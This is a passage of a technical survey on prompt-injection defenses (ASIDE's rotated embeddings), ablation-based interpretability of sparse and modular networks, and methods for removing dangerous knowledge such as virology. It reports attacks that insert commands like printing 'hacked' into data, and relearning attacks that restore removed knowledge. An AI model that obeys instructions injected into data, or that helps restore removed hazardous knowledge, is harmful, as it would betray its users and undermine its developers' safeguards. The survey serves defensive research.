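The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it. The surrounding software determines which text counts as data, so nothing written in an email can prevent the rotation. This structural claim holds for any weights, but whether the model ignores instructions in the data depends on training. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary examples that included no attacks. For comparison, they trained versions with normal embeddings, in which special markers and a prompt identified the data.

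To score separation, they added an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part of 9,160 inputs. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. They also ran attacks that add a command to print "hacked" after the data. Results for four of the models:

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, ASIDE | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, ASIDE |
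|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 47.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 43.7% |

Separation improved in every model, but this barely affected the attack on Llama 2 7B. The ordinary Qwen3 figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. Usefulness changed little in most models.

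The probes tested whether each layer of Llama 3.1 8B distinguishes instruction tokens from data tokens. Zverev and colleagues replaced the data with a random instruction in half of the examples so that wording would not reveal a token's type. With ASIDE, a linear probe was 100% accurate at the embedding layer, as expected given the rotation, and accuracy stayed higher than in the other models in all later layers. A rival design that adds a learned offset to data embeddings also started at 100%, but fell to about the level of the ordinary model.

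A network could learn to reverse the rotation in its early layers and then process its input as an ordinary model would. Zverev and colleagues checked for this by comparing the activations of the ASIDE and ordinary models at the last token. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rose from about 0 to 0.8 by layer 8 and ended near 0.7. The researchers conclude that training did not undo the rotation. Comparing two separately trained ordinary models would have provided a useful baseline, since their activations would not match perfectly either.

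Intervening on the embeddings gives more direct evidence that the model uses the distinction. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected instruction normal embeddings instead of rotated ones, the ASIDE model followed it almost twice as often.

Even so, the Llama model with perfect probe accuracy at its first layer still printed "hacked" in 41.3% of the attacks, compared with 43.3% for the ordinary version. The model can represent which text is data and still follow instructions in it. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, and attacks adapted to ASIDE might succeed more often.

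In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that models with shared embeddings and no enforced separation between instructions and data cannot guarantee resistance to prompt injection. Their proof shows that a model that behaves correctly on finitely many training examples may not do so for every other phrasing of an attack. This is weaker than showing that every such model must fail. They cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for, but they require a label that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter, whereas ASIDE fixes the label only at the input.

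An assistant has to read an email to summarise it, so blocking every path from the data to the output would not help. The data should affect what the answer says but not which instructions the model follows, and there is no agreed formula for that condition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists building a language model that provably keeps instructions and data apart as an open problem, and adds that even such a model could pass harmful text from an email into its tools.

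## Ablation experiments on sparse and modular networks

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Ablation instead tests which parts the network relies on by deleting them, and activation patching does so by giving them the values they have on another input. Such experiments can support a functional claim about a sparse or modular design, such as that one module does a certain job, but the result of an ablation depends on what the researcher substitutes for the deleted part.

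### What replaces a deleted part

Let a(x) be the activation of one part of the network on input x. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random.

Activation patching also uses a(x′), but the researcher chooses x′ to differ from x in one respect, such as whether a statement is true.

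Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. For a true statement x and a matching false statement x′, let m be the midpoint of a(x) and a(x′), and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation with a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the value for the opposite statement.

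Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so m = 4 and Δ = −2. If its average over the dataset is 4.5, mean ablation is a dose of 0.5, which removes only half of the signal. Zero ablation is a dose of −4, which pushes the network towards the wrong answer four times as hard as the false statement would. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron could therefore disagree about its importance because they used different methods.

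The result also depends on which inputs are averaged. In a much-studied task called indirect object identification, a model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". If the average is taken over sentences of this type, it still contains the information that a name comes next, so the experiment tests only how the network picks the right name. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* makes this point and identifies six ways in which ablation experiments often differ. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the average with the constant that harms performance least, so that the measured damage comes from the missing information rather than an unsuitable replacement.

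### Necessary and sufficient parts

In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of network parts that carries out a task. A circuit is sufficient if the network still does the task after researchers ablate everything else, and necessary if ablating the circuit alone destroys the network's performance.

If two modules can each do a task alone and the network accepts either answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If one module looks up a fact and another writes it out, the network needs both, so neither is sufficient alone. Deleting a module removes an ability only if the module is necessary for it. To explain a decision, a circuit must also be sufficient, because otherwise the explanation omits parts that contribute to the decision. Whether a module or circuit is necessary or sufficient depends on the test inputs, the required performance and the values that replace the ablated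 activations.

### Self-repair

Deleting an important part of a network often does less damage than its normal contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

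In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large because damage to one layer ought to spread to others. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

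The model in this study showed the effect even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect in individual attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer, and finds that the repair is usually incomplete.

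Ablation can make an essential circuit look almost irrelevant when other parts of the network compensate for its removal, an effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads contribute much of the preference for "Mary" over "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the gap between the two names' scores by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

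Gong and colleagues also prove that testing parts one at a time in the intact network cannot always reveal a backup. A completely dormant backup and a useless part can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when deleted. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, with the main circuit present and with it removed, and scores

growth = (effect with the main circuit removed) − (effect with it present)

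This score ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 94% figure to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of this particular circuit.

A network can appear to repair the damage from an ablation even if no other part switches on to compensate. Suppose one part adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever that part adds, leaving a net contribution of 6. Deleting the first part removes both effects, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, as if the network had repaired 40% of the damage.

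Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. They had four language models judge statements true or false and varied the dose to the one or two neurons that carried most of the judgement. If E is what a later part contributes to the right answer, their law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that part. A negative γ means that the part opposes the main signal even in the intact model. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses in between to within about 9% of its range. They had selected parts whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

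On either account, if ablating a part causes little damage, that is weak evidence that the part does little. A certifier who wants to show that only one module does a job should delete suspected backups along with it. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since even 20 parts have about a million.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes circuits large and hard to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

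After each training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The program also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. A table that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token stays dense, so the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens commonly follow which.

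Anyone can check this kind of sparsity by counting the zeros in the weights file. The count applies only to that file, because fine-tuning without the zeroing step could fill in the missing connections. A permanent mask over the zero weights would guarantee the sparsity by construction. But the purpose of the design was to make the network understandable to people, and establishing that requires experiments.

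Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a second program learned which nodes to keep and replaced the rest with their mean activations. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. The program searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

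The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. These circuits were sufficient by design, since the search required them to do the task without the other nodes. To test necessity, the researchers ablated only the circuit, and performance fell severely.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses mean ablation rather than activation patching because patching can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the nodes that copy the name unchanged. A circuit found by patching could omit those nodes and still score well.

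The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a high average leads the model to close two. Two tokens carrying the signal give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens, but only 0.02 in a text of 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close only one bracket at the end of a long nested list. The full model, with no nodes removed, made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The successful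 prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's low loss, because the search for nodes had not optimised for it.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of equal ability, and the researchers have not been able to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small modules that translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the dense model's output as expected, though they describe these results as preliminary.

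They also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In this test, swapping two values of a node should make no difference if the explanation treats them as equivalent. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with any value it normally takes should work as well as replacing it with the mean.

### Whether a search finds a circuit or creates one

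A search over nodes might assemble a circuit that does the task differently from the full network. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The replication mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. Four further tests suggested that the circuits often misrepresent the network.

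One test used a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the model had to answer "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. This rule appears in no story, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Some success is unsurprising because there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes from 10,000.

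Drori also compared nodes before and after the search. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the full network, as the pronoun task requires, but equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit still performed the task because the remaining nodes responded only to names. Another node identified questions in the circuit but not in the full network.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full network was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it was not relying on this shortcut. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and many of the circuits from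 the 77 runs that reached the required loss gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, are one cause. When the search deletes most nodes, the remaining activations are small, and the final normalisation magnifies them. A circuit with only a few of the nodes that push the output towards the right answer can then look as effective as the whole network. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, and it improved their answers on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another.

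Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is a mistake. The replication also differs from the original because it uses zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it required about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. One commenter on the post was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because mean ablation had generally done so in their own experiments.

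Another reply proposed a tougher test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete. Suppose two of these nodes contribute +5 and −5 to the answer. Deleting both changes nothing, so the circuit seems complete without them. An adversary would delete just one, and the circuit would fail. Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied this idea to a language model with 67 million weights. It split the weights into components and checked that the output stayed close to the original even when an adversary chose which of the supposedly unimportant components to remove.

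Restoring deleted weights can also test a circuit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found the circuits behind 100 classes in an image classifier, with a limit on how much normalisation could magnify the remaining activations. The circuits had to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang then deleted 70% of the network's weights, which harmed some classes badly, and restored only the deleted weights inside one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, measured over all the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For American alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after the deletion and returned to 92% when the circuit was restored. The circuits therefore contained much of what each class depended on.

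### Explaining individual weights

Circuits explain a model's behavior only on the tasks that researchers chose to test. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description can predict where a single weight matters across ordinary text (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*). They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions. One successful function returns "true" at the words "import" and "from".

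To score a description f, they switched the weight on only where f is true and calculated

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/(CE_∅ − CE₀)

where CE₀ is the normal loss, CE_∅ the loss without the weight, and CE_f the loss with the weight on only where f is true. They also calculated the recovery with the weight on only where f is false. A good description needed at least 75% recovery where f is true and at most 25% elsewhere. It could also apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions such as "everywhere".

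The table shows how many of the sampled non-zero weights had a description that passed reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The new samples made a large difference. On the text used to write the descriptions, the share was 37.3% for OpenAI's model and 12.0% for Pythia-70m.

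Sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still lack a reliable description. Some of them may have roles that this method cannot express, because its functions mostly use a few neighbouring tokens. A description also shows only where a weight matters, not what it computes there. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether the descriptions hold for unfamiliar kinds of text.

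### Softmax linear units

An earlier design tried to make neurons readable by changing how they activate. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, and softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1. If one neuron has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If two neurons have an input of 4, each gets about half the share, and the output is about (2, 2, 0, 0). The function therefore penalises features that spread over several neurons, and training should give each feature its own neuron.

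On its own, this function made the models worse at predicting text, but adding a normalisation layer after it restored performance. In blind tests, people could readily interpret about 60% of the neurons in these models, compared with 35% in ordinary models.

However, the added layer also weakens the penalty. It normalises the values by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which turns both the penalised values (2, 2, 0, 0) and the unpenalised values (4, 4, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). The penalty can therefore shrink a feature that is spread over several neurons, and the added layer can then restore it to full size. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models carried many features past the activation function in this way, and the recovery in performance supports this. The neurons were readable, but they may have represented only part of what the layer computed.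 If so, someone who examined only those neurons would have overestimated how much of the model they understood.

### Modular wiring and separate jobs

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure modular wiring by treating a network as a graph in which neurons are nodes and the size of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm called spectral clustering divides the neurons into groups S₁, …, S_k with a low normalised cut:

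cut = Σᵢ (weight of the connections that leave Sᵢ) / (weight of all connections of Sᵢ)

If a network is divided into two groups and a tenth of each group's connection weight goes to the other group, the cut is 0.2. For two equal groups chosen at random, it would be about 1. Sparse graphs are easier to divide even without meaningful structure, so the researchers compared each network with copies that had shuffled weights. Deleting small weights during training made simple fully connected networks easier to divide than their shuffled copies, but this did not hold for small convolutional networks.

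Zhang used a similar measure to test whether modular weights bring simpler decisions. The modularity gap is the cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network. Zhang deleted the less important weights of an image classifier and then retrained it to recover accuracy:

| Weights deleted | Modularity gap | Average circuit size (share of nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 15.0% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 15.8% |
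| 90% | 1.03 | 15.8% |

The weights became much more modular, but the circuits grew slightly and overlapped at least as much as before. The circuits contained fewer weights only because the whole network did. OpenAI's sparse models had smaller circuits, and Zhang suggests that the difference comes from when the weights are removed. Training with sparse weights can organise the computation around them, whereas deleting weights later only thins out a computation that a dense network has already learned.

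Training a network directly for modular wiring does not guarantee that its modules do separate jobs either. In *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to form clear clusters. The circuits for each class became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialised in particular classes. Similarly, Béna and Goodman found that two small modules specialised only weakly until almost no connections remained between them.

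In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested networks with explicit modules. They generated artificial data from a known set of rules, so they knew which rule produced each example. In some systems, a router received the correct rule for each example and sent the example to that rule's module. In others, the router had to learn the assignment during training. The systems with correct routing performed better and showed the benefits of specialisation. Learned routers often relied on a few modules or mixed several rules within one module, although the architecture allowed a separate module for each rule.

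Balancing the load across the experts in a mixture-of-experts model doesn't make them specialise. Suppose half of a model's tokens come from virology papers and half from recipes, and its router sends half of each kind to each of two experts. The load is balanced, but knowing which expert processed a token gives no information about its subject. If the router sent all the virology tokens to one expert and all the recipe tokens to the other, knowing the expert would give one bit of information about the subject.

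Even that would measure only where the tokens go. The recipe expert might also be able to handle virology, and the layers that the experts share might provide most of the virology ability. A researcher could test this by sending virology tokens to the recipe expert and measuring how much the loss rises, or by deleting the virology expert and checking whether other parts of the network take over its function.

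### Matching a network to an algorithm

The most ambitious functional claim is that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test this claim under the causal abstraction framework, a researcher first maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes one variable to the value it has on another input, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. If they always agree, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

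A flexible map can make this test too easy. Take a network that reads two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if they differ. Suppose its hidden activation has a distinct value for each of the four inputs. Here are two algorithms for the task:

1. Store a, then compare it with b.
2. Work out whether the bits differ, store the answer, then output it.

For the first algorithm, a four-line table can translate each activation into the pair (a, b). Changing a and translating back gives the activation for the new pair, and the network outputs the right answer. For the second, another table can translate each activation into the pair (whether the bits differ, a). Changing the first entry, which is the stored answer, and translating back also gives an activation with the right output. Both algorithms pass perfectly, although they store different things.

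Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also demonstrate this on language models whose weights were still random. The models could not do the indirect object task, but a sufficiently flexible map matched them to an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy, so the match was due to the map rather than the network.

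The usual answer is to allow only linear maps. If the hidden activations in the example are the two bits, a linear map, like a linear probe, can read off a but not whether the bits differ, so only the first algorithm passes. This restriction relies on networks storing their variables linearly, which they may not do. The image model in Fel and colleagues' experiments stored information about the background in a form that linear probes could barely read. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to limit how complex the maps can be if nonlinear ones are allowed.

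OpenAI's weight-sparse models avoid learned maps by treating individual neurons and channels as the units of explanation. But as Drori's nonsense task shows, choosing which nodes to keep also leaves a lot of freedom. A certifier can limit that freedom by running the same search on a network with random weights and on a meaningless task. The certifier should credit an explanation only if it clearly outperforms those controls and correctly predicts the full network's behavior on inputs not used in the search.

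## Removal and relearning tests of isolated knowledge

A developer who deletes a virology module wants to know how much virology knowledge remains in the network and how easily someone could restore the rest through training. Four methods published between 2024 and 2026 collect one kind of knowledge in a part of the network that an operator can delete. Training separate models on separate data shards isolates knowledge exactly, but only if all the data has been sorted correctly. The four methods use a single network instead, and most are meant to tolerate sorting errors.

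### Gradient routing

Training works backwards from the loss. For every intermediate value v in the network, the program computes how much the loss would change if v changed, by adding up the contributions of all the values u that v feeds into. In gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues multiply each contribution by a number α that depends on the training example:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v

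Here L is the loss, and the tilde marks the altered derivative. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection. α appears only in the backward calculation, so the predictions stay the same. An example can therefore use the whole network and still change only part of it.

To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
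2. Train on all the data. On selected tokens in labelled forget data, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below, so that the extra neurons do the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 700 million weights, sending the learning signal to 80 chosen neurons in each of the first eight layers whenever one of 20 words such as "virus", "RNA" or "vaccine" came up. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially harmed performance on both. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its biology knowledge by retraining on two of the biology texts. The loss stayed 0.18 above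 its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The biology increase was still 0.17 with the 20 routed words excluded, so the effect had spread beyond the labelled words. The experiment had no comparison model trained without biology, which makes it hard to tell how much biology knowledge remained.

### Selective gradient masking

Blocking the gradient at a neuron also cuts off everything behind that neuron, which disturbs the training of other weights. Forget data can still update the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards. Selective gradient masking, from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), instead computes all the gradients normally and then sets some of the weight updates to zero.

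The designer reserves a few neurons and attention heads in each layer as forget weights. All the others are retain weights. The rule depends on the batch:

| Batch | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | All | Forget weights only |
| Labelled retain data | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled data | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the forget weights to zero. The labelled retain batches have already trained the network to work without them.

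A labelled forget example never directly updates a retain weight, whatever the network learns. This guarantee does not cover indirect effects. Labelled biology text changes the forget weights, which help predict the next unlabelled batch, and the updates to the retain weights depend on that prediction. This indirect influence would disappear only if every batch were labelled.

Some weights belong to neither group. Shilov and colleagues treat the normalisation layers as shared. In an experiment on removing Spanish, they also let both languages update the word embeddings, since Spanish has many words that English lacks. A certificate that relies on the exact rule would have to list these weights as exceptions.

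### Absorption

The rule lets unlabelled forget data update every weight, including the retain weights. The hope is that the network will still store what it learns from these data in the forget weights, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that labelled examples first build useful features in the forget weights, and that these features then help to predict related unlabelled text. The small errors that remain on that text would drive little of the same learning in the rest of the network.

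The loss function makes this plausible. When a language model gives the correct next token a probability p, the learning signal for that token's score has size 1 − p. If the forget weights already bring p to 95%, the signal is 0.05. If they contribute nothing and p is 10%, the signal is 0.90, which would push the retain weights 18 times as strongly to learn the material.

Absorption can work only if the forget weights take part in predicting unlabelled text. In DEMix only one expert per layer is active at a time, so the forest expert could not help predict unlabelled forest stories. This is consistent with the poor result of deleting that expert.

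Cloud and colleagues found a more direct sign of absorption in a model with 303 million weights. They forced everything the model learned about predicting the word "California" through a single entry of its activation vectors. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had routed none of these words.

Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind absorption by measuring how strongly test stories would update each group of weights with all masking turned off. Spanish stories, the forget data, would mostly update the forget weights, as the hypothesis predicts. But the retain weights would receive updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of an update matters more than its size, but they did not test this. Roland and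 colleagues, who rely on absorption in GRAM, also say they have not yet investigated it directly. Absorption has therefore been observed repeatedly and has a reasonable explanation, but there is no theorem for predicting when it will occur.

### Counting leakage in tokens

How much unlabelled material reaches the retain weights is a matter for measurement. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and hid the labels of some of the Spanish. To score a model after deletion, they also trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish. Their leakage measure is

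leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because any story the filter misses stays in the training data and has its full effect.

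For the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million weights, leaked more at every share of unlabelled Spanish. The trend is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger models also had more training data and reserved a smaller fraction of their weights for Spanish. An eightfold range of sizes is also a narrow basis for predictions about models thousands of times larger.

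Even a small leakage ratio can amount to a lot of training text. At a leakage of 0.007, ten billion unlabelled tokens would have the effect of 70 million ordinary ones, which may be plenty for a model that learns quickly. The measure also averages over all the Spanish text, so a model that had learned a few passages very well could score the same as one that had learned all of the text slightly.

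Leakage may also be somewhat higher than reported. Deleting weights can leave a model with unreasonably low probabilities for some words, which inflates the loss even though the problem is easy to correct. In their other experiments, Shilov and colleagues corrected it by training one adjustable number per vocabulary entry before measuring the loss. They skipped this step when measuring leakage to keep the comparison across sizes simple.

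### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An existing classifier assigned each article one topic, and the articles labelled as biology, 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget data. Biology also appears in articles on other topics, so the labels contained natural errors. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons.

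They compared the result with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To compare the losses, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach each one. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 1% of the computation.

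| Test text | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filters' penalties in the last row are negative because the freed computation was used to train those models on more general text. Shilov and colleagues give the general penalty of their method as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

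Deleting the forget weights accounts for only part of the 99%, because the model had learned little biology to begin with. Its penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion. A second configuration reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology data update some shared weights. Its penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% after, so its full model was far better at biology than the first configuration's, and its stripped model was somewhat better. The first configuration is acceptable for a developer who only wants biology to be absent, but probably not for one who also wants to offer the full model to vetted researchers.

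For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of half biology and half other text, until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything:

| Starting model | Steps needed | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Gradient masking, forget weights deleted | 350 | 92 million |
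| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

RMU, which alters a finished model, mostly hid the biology. The other three models had to learn it at about the same pace.

The stripped model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered ones, and a weaker model may learn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by starting from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were equally weak. In that comparison, the stripped model needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, though its loss on biology fell faster at the start. They infer that some of the knowledge was removed only shallowly and a substantial part more deeply. A single step count doesn't show this difference, so a certificate should give the whole loss curve, or at least the number of steps needed to reach several loss levels.

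Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small. They tested neither mixture-of-experts models nor weapons-related knowledge, and biology made up a larger share of their training data than dangerous material probably would. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous abilities, so all the evidence comes from measurements of loss. A repeat with articles on warfare as the forget data produced a similar pattern.

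### GRAM

GRAM, from July 2026, extends the idea to several subjects at once, each with its own removable module next to a shared core. In the 800-million-weight model, the training rules are looser than in selective gradient masking:

- General text uses the core and, one time in five, a randomly chosen module as well. It updates whatever it uses.
- Virology text uses the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the core half the time.

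Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the 800-million-weight run, they were frozen for only half the virology batches. Training on the other half directly updated the general-purpose weights, which no switch removes. GRAM's isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and it has no equivalent of the exact rule about labelled data.

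Roland and colleagues measured how the degree matters by varying the share of these batches that update the core, in a small model trained on children's stories. The scores are compute ratios, for which 1 means as good as an ordinary model:

| Model | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, core never updated | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
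| GRAM, core always updated | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

More updates to the core make the model better at everything, including the topics it should lack. With no such updates, GRAM performed worse on the removed topics than a model never trained on them. Successful removal can't explain all of that gap. Part of it arose because this version was also worse at general stories.

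The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each of the four special subjects. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, and with adapters trained on top of a frozen core. All three approaches performed about equally well on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, but GRAM needed only one training run instead of the five used for filtering. GRAM also performed better than the adapters when several subjects were switched on together, although it had never trained with all its modules active.

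Adapters isolate knowledge exactly if every label is right, because the developer freezes the core before training on the special subjects. GRAM's isolation is not exact, but it weakens far less when labels are missing, as the earlier comparison with half the labels withheld showed. Which method is safer depends on how well the developer can label the data.

In the relearning test, the attacker could train on the half-million tokens available for each removed subject for up to 200 passes. Roland and colleagues recorded the best loss reached on unseen text. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the unlearning method MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

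They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM gave results close to those of data filtering at every size. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, and the less it recovered in the relearning test.

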